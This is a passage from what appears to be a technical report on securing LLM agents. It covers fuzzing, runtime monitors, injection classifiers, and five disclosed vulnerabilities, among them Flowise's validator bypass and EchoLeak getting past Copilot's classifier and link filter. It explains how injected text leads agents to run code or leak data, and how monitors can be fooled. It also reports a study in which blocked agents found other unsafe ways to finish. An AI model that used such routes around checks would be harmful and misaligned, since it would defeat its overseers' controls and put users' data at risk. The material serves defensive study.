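AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and AgentDoS each tested 20 open-source agents, but the three samples include only 34 different agents, and ten appear in all three. The researchers chose them mainly for their popularity on GitHub. AgentFuzz and AgentDoS also required agents to have a web service, which makes them easier to attack from outside. The high share of flawed agents may therefore not hold for a company's internal assistant or a commercial product with a security team.

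Each of the three studies also ran its agents with a single model (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, respectively). A flaw in the code remains when the model changes, but requests that used to reach it may stop working, and others may start to work. Saved test requests therefore need to run again after a model change.

Outsiders find commercial agents harder to test because they usually lack the source code that these three fuzzers need to find sinks. They can still use a black-box fuzzer such as AgentVigil if the vendor permits it and they can tell whether an attack has succeeded. The company that built the office assistant can test it more easily because it has the host code, can record every tool call, and can specify which employees may see which records.

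## Runtime monitoring

Fuzzing a copy of the office assistant shows how it handles the testers' emails. In use, the assistant will read emails that no tester has seen and run scripts that the model has just written. A runtime monitor can check each script at the only time possible, after the model writes it and before the code runner executes it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that companies should expect some attacks to succeed, no matter how carefully they have tested. They model their approach on endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously watches a company's computers and follows set procedures when something goes wrong.

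Monitoring covers three jobs, each of which supports a different claim. A recorder stores what happened so that someone can investigate later, and a company with good records can say that it could reconstruct an attack. A detector, usually a classifier, estimates whether a piece of text contains an injection. If the detector has been tested, the company can say how often it catches attacks like those in the test. An enforcer compares each proposed action with an explicit rule and stops the actions that break it, so it is the only one of the three that can support the claim that something never happens.

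### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of an enforcer that watches a program's steps and halts the program just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

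1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. They all have the form "this bad thing never happens".

Suppose the company has given the office assistant a tool for sending email. The monitor could enforce a rule that the assistant sends no email outside the company once it has read the customer database. It needs to store only whether a database query has taken place. It permits every email until the first query, and after that it blocks any email to someone outside the company. Schneider's own example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, works the same way.

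The rule "no secret influences this message" fails the first condition. An email saying only "Please call us" reveals a debt if the assistant sends it only to customers who owe a lot, but not if everyone who complained gets it. The monitor may observe the same steps in both cases. The cases differ in what the assistant would have done if the debt had been smaller, which the monitor can't observe because that run never took place.

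As Schneider points out, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a rule stricter than a ban on leaks alone. For example, a ban on outside email after a query also blocks a harmless reply about opening hours. Information-flow designs such as Fides check labels on the data instead, while Sightline estimates influence and accepts a known error rate.

This kind of monitor also can't enforce some other useful rules. It can't guarantee that every complaint gets an answer, because an unfinished run could still produce one. A rule that every answer arrives within a minute does have a definite moment of violation, but the monitor can't enforce it either, because the minute still runs out after the monitor halts the assistant.

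Even for an enforceable rule, enforcement depends on how the monitor connects to the application. Schneider requires the monitor, like any reference monitor, to see every relevant step and resist tampering. He also requires it to have enough control to stop the next step. He warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. The office assistant may be able to send messages through the chat window and the code runner as well as the email tool.

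### AgentSpec: rules that people write

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response. The ban on outside email could look like this:

```
rule @no_outside_mail
trigger send_email
check has_read_customer_data
      !is_company_address
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The response applies only if every condition is true. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prepared action, or have the model re-evaluate its plan. An assessor shouldn't count re-evaluation as enforcement, because it relies on the model, which an attacker may be manipulating.

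AgentSpec connects to LangChain's agent loop before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. Its rule conditions are ordinary Python functions that someone has to write, so the rule above is only as reliable as the function that recognizes a company address.

The researchers tested the language on a coding agent, using 30 risky requests in each of 25 categories. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of those same risks. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). Most of the unflagged programs belong to two categories in which the agent hadn't written the requested flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so precision was about 83%.

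These results show that AgentSpec can express rules for known risks, but not that a company would think of the right rules for its own assistant. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules for a household robot. The rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they rarely interfered without reason but missed almost three in ten dangerous cases. Reviewers of generated rules should therefore look mainly for missing rules, which are harder to notice than wrong ones.

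### When the monitor misreads the action

A correct rule fails if the monitor misinterprets the action it is checking. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports on GuardFall, a weakness that the security company Adversa AI described after surveying coding and computer-use agents. Ten of the eleven agents could let a harmful command run, because a filter that reads a command as text can interpret it differently from the shell, the program that executes it. Only Continue, which evaluates commands in several stages, blocked everything the researchers tried.

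GuardFall breaks one of Schneider's requirements, that the monitor's input must correspond to what the program does. Adding more forbidden words to a filter doesn't fix this. AgentSpec also checks the text of generated code, and describes these checks as an initial safeguard that data-flow analysis could improve.

For the office assistant, a rule that searches each script for network commands would have the same weakness. Running the scripts without a network connection would block network access without any need to analyze them. An assessor who finds a command filter should therefore ask what else would limit a command that the filter missed.

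### ActGov: rules that a model proposes

Writing rules by hand becomes laborious when an agent has dozens of tools. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, give most of this work to a language model and check the result before anyone uses it:

1. A language model proposes rules, based on the tools' specifications, records of harmless tasks, and attacks that earlier rules failed to stop.
2. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, searches for a case in which the rules violate a fixed security requirement.
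3. If Z3 finds such a case, the model revises the rules and the search begins again.
4. Administrators review the finished rules, which then stay fixed while the agent runs.

In step 2, Z3 looks for a record r and a decision v such that

Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

The record r describes a tool call using a limited number of fields, each with a few possible values. One field might indicate whether the recipient's address came from an untrusted source. Domain(r) means that r is a possible record, P(r, v) that the rules give it the decision v (allow or deny), and A(r, v) that this decision meets the security requirement. The rules meet the requirement for every possible record if no r and v satisfy Domain(r) and P(r, v) but not A(r, v).

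The proof doesn't show that a record describes the real tool call correctly. The host code can fill in some fields directly, such as the name of the tool. For others, a language model has to read text and choose among fixed values. If the model mislabels an attacker's address as coming from the user, the verified rules will apply the permission for a user's address, and the email will go out. People also have to choose the security requirements, and Z3 can't detect a missing one.

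The researchers developed the rules on half of the attack cases in AgentDojo and AgentDyn and tested them on the other half. The table shows the results, in percent, for an agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Rules | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
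| None | 76.7 | 8.6 | 87.8 | 6.1 |
| Developed on the same benchmark | 60.0 | 0.7 | 75.5 | 0 |
| Developed on the other benchmark | 10.0 | 0 | 22.4 | 0 |

Of AgentDyn's 280 test attacks, ActGov reduced the number that succeeded from about 24 to two. It also completed most of the tasks that the undefended agent could, whereas CaMeL again completed none. This is good evidence that checking rules at each call can work for tasks that no one can plan in advance.

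The last row shows that the rules block nearly everything when the work is unfamiliar, which is safe but makes the agent almost useless. If the company connected the office assistant to the courier's server, parcel questions might fail until someone extended the rules, and an impatient administrator might be tempted to loosen them too far.

The choice of model to write the rules also made a difference, much more to how much legitimate work the rules allowed than to how many attacks they stopped. In a separate test on AgentDyn, Zhang and colleagues removed the human review and compared three models as rule writers. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases with all three sets of rules, but the agent completed 53.3% of tasks with the best set and only about 30% with each of the other two.

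### Rules about the history of a run

Some harmful calls look legitimate until the monitor compares them with earlier steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two banking runs in which an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account whose number appears only in an email. The three calls are the same in both runs, so a monitor that examines just the last one would have to allow both transfers or block both.

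The researchers expressed such rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that a rule can refer to earlier events, "first-order" that it can apply to every payee or file without naming each one, and "metric" that it can include time limits. The rule for the banking example is:

always, for every payee p: if transfer(p), then at some earlier point known(p)

The evaluation replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, without operating an agent. The records came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attack chains in which every step before the last looks harmless. The evaluation began with five general rules that required prior approval for deletions, payments, disabling protection, sending data out, and changing settings.

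| Records | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

Two other monitors flagged the same number of STAC chains, and one of them uses an algorithm with a machine-checked proof. The software therefore probably applied the rules correctly, and the errors come from the rules and the records.

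The rules raise false alarms far too often to be used for automatic blocking. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because the agent's job is to pay people. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review.

The logic contributed very little to these results. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, and only six of the STAC chains did. Without an approval, a rule that requires one flags every risky action, just as a list of keywords would. Better records wouldn't have helped with AgentDojo, because its agent works alone after a single message from the user, who has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations in which the agent must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of runs contained a user's permission before a change. An assessor should therefore check both that the office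 assistant's log has a field for approvals and that the assistant pauses for an answer.

The rule about known payees did use the history. Compared with flagging every payment, it lowered the false-alarm rate in the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 79.2% to 70%. Those false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

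Attackers can also target a monitor's own records. The first version of the payee rule trusted parts of the record that an attacker can write, so an attacker could defeat it in 94% of the flagged banking runs. The improved version accepts a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent itself made. It stopped the tested attack completely and detected as many of the original attacks as the first version. Without an attack on the monitor, the two versions gave identical results, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the weakness.

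An offline study can't show how an agent reacts when a monitor blocks it. The agent might give up, ask the user, or reach the same harmful result by another route. The study also doesn't show how many of the flagged harmless tasks would have failed. The records had no timestamps, so the researchers could only test rules with time limits, such as consent that expires after 24 hours, on logs they had written themselves. The rules also can't judge the meaning of text. On R-Judge, a collection that includes many cases of harmful advice and privacy leaks, the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

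### What to log

To let a monitor check rules about past events, Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, the approval, the session, the state before the event, the state after it, and how far the monitor should trust the event's origin. They note that the program around an agent has all of this information when it makes a tool call, so recording it adds little overhead.

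These fields describe actions. An investigator also needs to know which text led to them, and the necessary records depend on the attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list 14 categories of threat. For prompt injection and for inputs designed to slip past safety checks, their position paper recommends the following:

| How the attack arrives | What to record |
|---|---|
| The user's own message | The full text of the prompt |
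| A retrieved document | Its identifier, rank, source and latest change, the retrieved text, and a hash that reveals later alterations |
| A tool result | Its fields, data types and length, whether it reads like data or an instruction, and its position in the prompt |
| Disguised characters | The text before and after standardizing its characters, and the number of invisible ones |
| Harmless wording with a harmful purpose | How far the request differs from normal requests, and whether different classifiers disagree about its purpose |
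| Images or outputs of earlier steps | File descriptions, text extracted from images, and which outputs the program used again as inputs |

Some of these signals would raise many false alarms in the office assistant. A tool result that reads like an instruction may be suspicious when the tool normally returns numbers, but customers' emails are full of instructions, such as requests to cancel an order. The paper argues for collecting the records but doesn't show how many attacks each would reveal.

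The action log and the text log are most useful together. If an answer contains another customer's spending, the action log shows which database query retrieved it, and the text log shows which emails were in the prompt at the time. Without a shared session number, an investigator would have to guess which entries match. Even with complete logs, an investigator can't prove from them which email caused the query, because all forty were in the same prompt. But the logs narrow the search, and the investigator can then repeat the run without the suspicious email.

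Such logs contain customers' data, so the company needs to restrict access to them and delete old ones. When deciding how long to keep them, it has to consider that it may need them to investigate an attack discovered months later.

### Classifiers for injected text

A detector checks text before it reaches the model, or checks the model's answer. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compares three open-source products that combine several detection techniques. Some techniques use a small language model trained to separate attacks from harmless text. Others ask a general-purpose model to judge the text, or measure its similarity to known attacks. A canary check places a secret word in the developer's instructions and raises an alarm if the word appears in an answer.

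The researchers tested the products on 11,000 prompts that had made an application reveal its instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts. The canary checks were ineffective as implemented. Of the complete products, Vigil was best at minimizing false alarms, and Rebuff had the best overall balance. All of these attacks came from the user, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the products detect instructions hidden in a customer's email.

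High scores for prompt injection detectors often reflect how closely the test resembles the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a classifier on prompts built from shared templates. Accuracy was 100% on a random tenth of these prompts held out for testing. It fell to 75.5% when the training data excluded three types of attack and the test consisted mostly of those. The lower figure is more relevant when attackers try something new.

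Ready-made classifiers also vary widely in accuracy. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two trained specifically to detect prompt injection. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's detected 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. If these rates applied to the office assistant's forty emails, ProtectAI's classifier would withhold one or two legitimate messages and let nearly all malicious ones through. Deepset's would withhold about 33 of the forty, making the employee's list of complaints useless.

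Using a general-purpose model to judge the text also involves a trade-off between detection and false alarms. The same study tested four versions of the judge's instructions on about 10,000 texts. One version caught 11% of indirect injections with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with a rate of 18.9%. A vendor's detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and the exact configuration.

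False alarms are especially common when harmless text resembles an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on material that included harmless prompts about security topics. One detector with an F1 score above 98% on familiar data blocked about a third of the harmless prompts that came from public collections. For the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves, no alarm threshold gave an F1 score of at least 95% while keeping false alarms on these prompts below 10%.

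Training on harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written in the same style, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so a normal mailbox should produce fewer. Even so, a customer who writes "please disregard my previous message" is using language that appears in many attacks. A company should measure false alarms on its own mail before letting a classifier withhold anything.

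The attacks in PIDS-Bench also don't adapt to the detector, so the benchmark's scores don't cover an attacker who keeps rewording an email. A classifier can reduce the number of attacks that reach the model and alert the security team to a campaign, but an assessor shouldn't relax the limits on the assistant's tools because a classifier is in place.

### Delay, blocked work and late alarms

The delay depends mostly on who or what makes the decision. AgentSpec's rules take milliseconds. ActGov runs its solver before deployment, so the live agent doesn't wait for a proof, but it still waits whenever a language model fills in part of a record. Human approval takes much longer.

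A larger drawback of enforcement is that it can keep agents from finishing legitimate tasks. In a test on safe household tasks, AgentSpec's rules reduced the completion rate modestly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. A review by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of customer-service agents with much worse results. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to continue. The reviewers call this the "verifier tax" and give the evidence their lowest rating because it comes from one study. It is still a good reason to test an enforcer with a live agent and to count safely completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

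An alarm may also come too late. In the AgentDojo records, the five general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, usually only one call ahead. In another 17.7% the alarm came at the harmful call itself, and in 29.9% there was no alarm. On STAC, the alarm came early in only 11.8% of all chains and at the last step in 61.5%. A monitor that approves each call before it runs can still stop an attack at the last step, but one that reads the log a few seconds later can only report it.

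The company can decide which actions should wait for the monitor by considering which ones it could undo. If the office assistant produces a wrong total, an employee can recalculate it, so a log and a later alarm may be enough. An email containing customer records can't be recalled once it has left the company, so the call that sends it should wait for the monitor's decision. If the monitor fails or doesn't respond, the host code should not send the email.

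## Disclosed vulnerabilities followed through the methods

Making an action wait for a check helps only if the check works. In two vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 and 2026, the attack succeeded even though checks were running. These two and three others are useful test cases because nobody planted them for a benchmark, and in each one the defense fails at a different point between the model's output and the harm.

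### Langroid: a calculation that the model writes

Langroid is a Python framework for building language-model applications. One of its agents, LanceDocChatAgent, answers questions about a collection of documents. The model fills in a query plan, one field of which can contain a calculation for the program to run on a table. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) traces a vulnerability in this agent to a function that passes the field to the eval function of pandas, a library for working with tables. Like Python's own eval, pandas' eval can do much more than arithmetic.

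An attacker only has to influence what the model reads. The model then writes a malicious expression and eval runs it, which can let the attacker take over the machine. Most programmers would hesitate to pass text from a web form to eval, but this vulnerability may have gone unnoticed because a field in a query plan looks more like the program's own data.

Nobody has published how the flaw was found, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) lists the discovery method as "UNKNOWN". According to Debian's *CVE-2025-46725*, version 0.53.15 sanitizes the input by default "to tackle the most common attack vectors", and the documentation now warns about the risk. Less common attacks may still work, so an assessor should still treat the field as a route from the model to running code and check that sanitizing is still on.

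The pattern had been public since 2023, when LangChain's LLMMathChain received CVE-2023-29374. Ma and colleagues use that flaw to illustrate model-generated code reaching an operation that runs it. The office assistant's spending script follows the same pattern. If employees only need sums, the host code could add the numbers itself, and the model would not need to generate code.

### Flowise: a validator that wasn't enough

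Developers use Flowise to build language-model applications by connecting blocks in a drag-and-drop editor. One block, the CSV agent, answers questions about a table. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), which covers an earlier flaw in this agent, describes how it works:

1. The program reads the table and extracts the names and data types of its columns.
2. It puts these and the user's question into a prompt that asks the model for Python code.
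3. A validator compares the code with a list of forbidden patterns and rejects it if any of them match.
4. Otherwise, the program runs the code in Pyodide, a version of Python for JavaScript environments.

Flowise's developers evidently knew that the last step was dangerous. In the prompt, they told the model not to use system or file operations and warned that the program would reject code containing them. But they ran Pyodide without a sandbox, so any code that passed the validator had the rights of the server process. The list of patterns couldn't cover every way of writing a forbidden operation in Python. Anyone who could send the agent a question could attack the server, even without an account.

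Version 3.1.0 fixed the earlier flaw, and GitLab published its entry for that flaw on April 21, 2026. Two days later, Dre Cura of TrendAI Research reported another flaw, CVE-2026-70477, in the same part of the program (Zero Day Initiative, *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) lists 3.1.1 as the tested version, in which harmful generated code could still pass the validator and run outside a sandbox.

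SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* explains that version 3.1.3 rejects all generated code containing an import, the usual way for Python code to load other modules. The new rule is simpler and stricter, but it still accepts or rejects code based on its text, as the command filters in GuardFall did.

In the advisories for the two flaws, the Zero Day Initiative attributes the later one to insufficient sanitizing of the data that goes into the prompt, while GitLab attributes the earlier one to the missing sandbox. GitLab's explanation is more useful to a developer, who can add a sandbox but can't reliably filter out prompt injection. GitLab also describes an attack that needs no prompt injection. A logged-in user could connect the agent to their own server in place of a model, and Flowise would evaluate the code that the server returned. Testing the model's resistance to malicious questions would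 not have revealed this attack.

Flowise fixed a related flaw in the same release. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69264* (2026), the program inserted part of the user's file data directly into a Python template and ran the result without applying either of its validators. Because this path contains no model call, ordinary taint analysis could follow it from source to sink.

Even the version numbers in a vulnerability record need checking. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), the description gives 3.1.3 as the fixed version, but the version field lists only releases before 3.1.2 as affected. A company running 3.1.2 would pass a check that relied on that field.

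### Markdownify: a tool that reads any file

The Markdownify server (mcp-markdownify-server), whose web tool could reach internal networks, also has a tool for retrieving Markdown files. Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk found that this tool could read other files as well (CVE-2025-5273). According to Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025), an attacker can write a prompt that, once it reaches an application using the server, lets the application read arbitrary files from the server's machine.

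In this case the model chooses a tool and supplies the location of a file, and the server opens the file. The model doesn't write any code. During the attack the tool does its normal job, but with an argument it should have rejected. Snyk's advisory names Onitza-Klugman but doesn't describe his method, and it doesn't mention any check that the attack had to overcome.

After the application reads a file, the contents have to reach the attacker before they are stolen. This may partly explain the medium severity score of 6.9 in OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025). An assessor should still check whether the contents could leave the application. In the office assistant, for example, such a tool could read a password file into the prompt, and a chat window that loads outside images could then send the password to the attacker.

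When Snyk published its advisory on May 28, 2025, the developers had added a fix to the source code but had not released it, so people who installed the package still got the vulnerable code. OSV now lists all versions before 1.0.0 as affected. A company can use that listing to choose a version, but someone still has to read the new code to find out which folders the tool can reach.

### vLLM: harm before the tool call exists

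vLLM, the program for serving models, has to turn a model's text into structured tool calls. Models write these calls in different formats, so vLLM has several parsers. In July 2025, a contributor, ranpox (2025), submitted a parser for the XML format of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model.

The parser receives each argument as text and converts it to a number or a list, or leaves it as text. Miggo locates the flaw in this conversion. If a value matched none of the standard types and was not valid JSON, a common data format, the parser passed it to Python's eval as a last resort.

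According to the vLLM advisory (2025), an attacker needed access to the server and had to get the model to pass code as an argument. The attack also required that the operator had enabled tool calling with this parser and that the argument's type was undefined or unrecognized. The model only passed the attacker's text to the parser, which ran it with eval.

The code could run even if none of the available tools was dangerous, because it ran while vLLM was still parsing the tool call. A permission check or approval screen that waits for a finished call would have come too late to stop it.

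Of the five cases, only this one has a public record of a warning before release. Gemini Code Assist, an automated code reviewer, marked the use of eval in ranpox's submission as "critical" because users can influence the model's output. It added that the parser didn't need eval, since the existing code would return the value as text if the other conversions failed. A maintainer tested the parser locally and merged it the same day, commenting, "I'm force merging this to unblock model usage, after lint."

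vLLM disclosed CVE-2025-9141 on August 20, 29 days later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists two affected versions, 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. The next release, 0.10.1.1, removed the call to eval, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*. The automated reviewer had asked for the same change before the merge.

### EchoLeak: permitted steps that add up to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. It searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reports how the security team Aim Labs found a way to extract data from Copilot. The attack is "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click anything.

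In EchoLeak, the attacker controls one email. When Copilot retrieves it, the email's instructions enter the prompt alongside the employee's private data. Willison (2025) groups EchoLeak with attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the model copies private data into a link's address. A request to that address sends the data to the attacker's server. He attributes such leaks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

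Searching mail, reading the results and including links in answers are all part of Copilot's normal work. The harm comes from combining them, as it did when auditors got Comet to send out a user's Gmail messages.

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot already had a classifier for injected prompts and a filter that removed links, but that the attack got past both.

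Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to install anything. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* adds that there was no evidence of malicious use, and quotes Microsoft's description of CVE-2025-32711, a single sentence about "AI command injection" that discloses information over a network. The description doesn't show whether Microsoft blocked the route by which data could leave or improved the classifier. The difference matters because a better classifier might stop this email but still miss other malicious ones.

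### The cases against the methods

"Caught" and "missed" in the table refer to published events. Where the record doesn't show whether a method caught the flaw, the words in brackets are an inference from what the method can examine.

| Case | Threat modeling | Architecture review | Static analysis | Fuzzing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, with LLMMathChain | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: uncertain) |
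| Flowise | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: uncertain) | Not recorded (inference: uncertain) | Missed |
| Markdownify | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: uncertain) | Not recorded (inference: uncertain) |
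| vLLM | Not recorded (inference: likely to miss) | Not recorded (inference: uncertain) | Caught | Not recorded (inference: uncertain) | Not recorded (inference: likely to miss) |
| EchoLeak | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: likely to catch) | Not recorded (inference: likely to miss) | Not recorded (inference: uncertain) | Missed |

Only three of the 25 cells are based on a published event. Advisories usually list the finder, the affected versions and the dangerous function, but rarely the method of discovery. The developers of these programs may have used threat models or scanners without publishing the results.

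Two of the three recorded cells, those for Flowise's validator and Microsoft's classifier, count as monitoring because both tools checked text while the application was running. These two checks failed, but an enforcer with a different rule might have done better. In the third case, vLLM, an automated reviewer read the source code, which is static analysis in the broad sense but not taint analysis. Many scanners would probably have flagged the call to eval too, simply because it is there.

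Static analysis can find the Langroid vulnerability only if the tool's list of sinks includes pandas' eval function, which is easy to overlook, as well as Python's own. In Flowise, an analyzer could find the path from the model to the running code but then discard it because it accepted the validator as an adequate sanitizer. TaintP2X's final review discards paths that it considers adequately sanitized.

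A fuzzer could easily reach vLLM's parser by sending it invented model outputs. But the submitted parser caught every ordinary error from eval, logged a warning and continued. The fuzzer would therefore trigger few crashes and would need a harmless probe like AgentFuzz's.

Threat modeling probably does worst on the vLLM vulnerability, because a data flow diagram usually shows the path from the model to a tool as a single arrow, without the parser that sits between them. An analyst who treats the parser as a separate process and asks what it does with malformed arguments is more likely to find the flaw.

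The reverse is true of EchoLeak. An analyst can see outsiders' mail, private documents and outgoing links even on a fairly rough diagram, but a taint analyzer would raise the same alarm about every answer Copilot gives. A fuzzer could detect the leak using a planted secret if one of its emails got past the classifier.

All of these inferences were made in hindsight. After an advisory has pointed out Flowise's missing sandbox, it is easy to believe that a reviewer would have noticed it.

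### Sinks and combinations

In four of the five cases, the harm happens at an identifiable line of code. Langroid, Flowise and vLLM evaluate model-generated text, and Markdownify opens a file. An assessor can search for these operations without predicting the model's behavior. The automated reviewer of vLLM's parser only had to detect that users could influence the model's output and that eval would run it, without finding a prompt that worked.

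EchoLeak has no such line. Copilot has to display links, and displaying one is harmless when the address contains nothing private, so labeling that operation a sink would not be enough to identify the problem. Recognizing it requires knowing where the data came from and who may receive it, which calls for a threat model, an architecture review or a monitor that tracks the history of a run.

Markdownify is less clear than the other sink cases. An analyzer can find the operation that opens the file, but opening files is the tool's purpose. It may not be able to tell from the code alone whether a particular file is off limits, because that depends on a rule about folders that somebody has to write.

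Finding the sink wasn't always the main difficulty, either. Flowise's developers had found theirs and put a validator in front of it, and vLLM's maintainers had a written warning. An assessment that lists dangerous operations should therefore also record what the developers did about each one and whether that protection would hold against hostile model output.

Five cases are too few to show how common each kind of flaw is, and these were chosen because they differ. Larger collections suggest that recognizable sinks are common. Generated code and queries account for most of LiLCVE, and Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of coding error.

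Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) reach a similar conclusion about web applications in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*. They argue that the model usually gives an attacker a way to reach an existing weakness rather than creating a new one. To test part of this, they built a web application whose model could be induced to make the server send unwanted requests, and ran five attack scenarios against seven models. Success varied substantially between models in the same application. On this evidence, the surrounding code determines whether there is a flaw, and the choice of model affects how often an attack works.

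Their evidence is too narrow to support the general claim fully. They based three of their eight attack types, including the one they tested, on analogy with documented cases. They also left out attacks that make a model write harmful code, the most common kind in LiLCVE.

Disclosure policies like OpenClaw's also make a new vulnerability like Langroid's more likely to get a public entry than one like EchoLeak. Vulnerabilities with recognizable sinks may therefore make up a smaller share of those in deployed applications than of those in the databases.

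A blind test would provide better evidence. Teams of assessors would receive the versions of these programs from just before the fixes, mixed with unaffected programs, without knowing which were which. Each team would use one method and record what it found. Only Microsoft could supply the old version of Copilot.

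## Fixes, updates and what can be claimed

After an assessor finds a flaw, a developer has to repair it, and someone has to check the repair. Flowise's CSV agent took more than one attempt to repair. Ma and colleagues measured how difficult such repairs are by asking AI coding agents to repair the flaws in LiLCVE.

### Twenty combinations of agent and model

The researchers turned all 116 entries related to language models into repair tasks, covering the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and the 75 flaws that need no model output. Each task included a description of the flaw with no hints about the fix. They also prepared 429 security tests and 411 functionality tests. Every security test had to work as an attack on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one, and every functionality test had to pass on both. A patch counted as successful only if the program still built, all the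 attacks failed and all the functionality tests passed.

Five repair agents, each paired with four models, repaired on average 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the other flaws. All 20 combinations did worse on the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, by 1 to 23 percentage points. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Newer models may well do better, so the differences between kinds of flaw are more useful than the rates.

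The paper also gives a gap of 15.5 points to conventional software flaws, but that figure relies on published leaderboard scores for other sets of tasks. The comparison with the 75 flaws is fairer because the same agents worked under the same rules, though other differences may still explain part of the gap. The odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for the LLM-in-the-loop group. Adjusting for programming language, severity, year and the other recorded factors together raised that ratio to 0.78, for which the paper gives no margin of error.

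Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one of the five categories. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some categories contain only three or four flaws. If every flaw had been equally hard, with a 26% chance of repair, about 15 of the 20 would have had an empty category by luck alone. Adding up the results of all the combinations gives a better picture:

| Category | Flaws | Successful repairs | Share |
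|---|---|---|---|
| Parsed output | 3 | 33 of 60 attempts | 55% |
| Generated code | 20 | 135 of 400 | 34% |
| Generated queries | 7 | 16 of 132 | 12% |
| Tool actions | 7 | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| Rendered output | 4 | 5 of 64 | 8% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that generated code is easier to deal with because the dangerous call, such as eval, is visible in one place. A program that sends model-written queries to a database can't just stop sending them, so the repair has to separate harmful queries from useful ones.

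### Half-repaired programs

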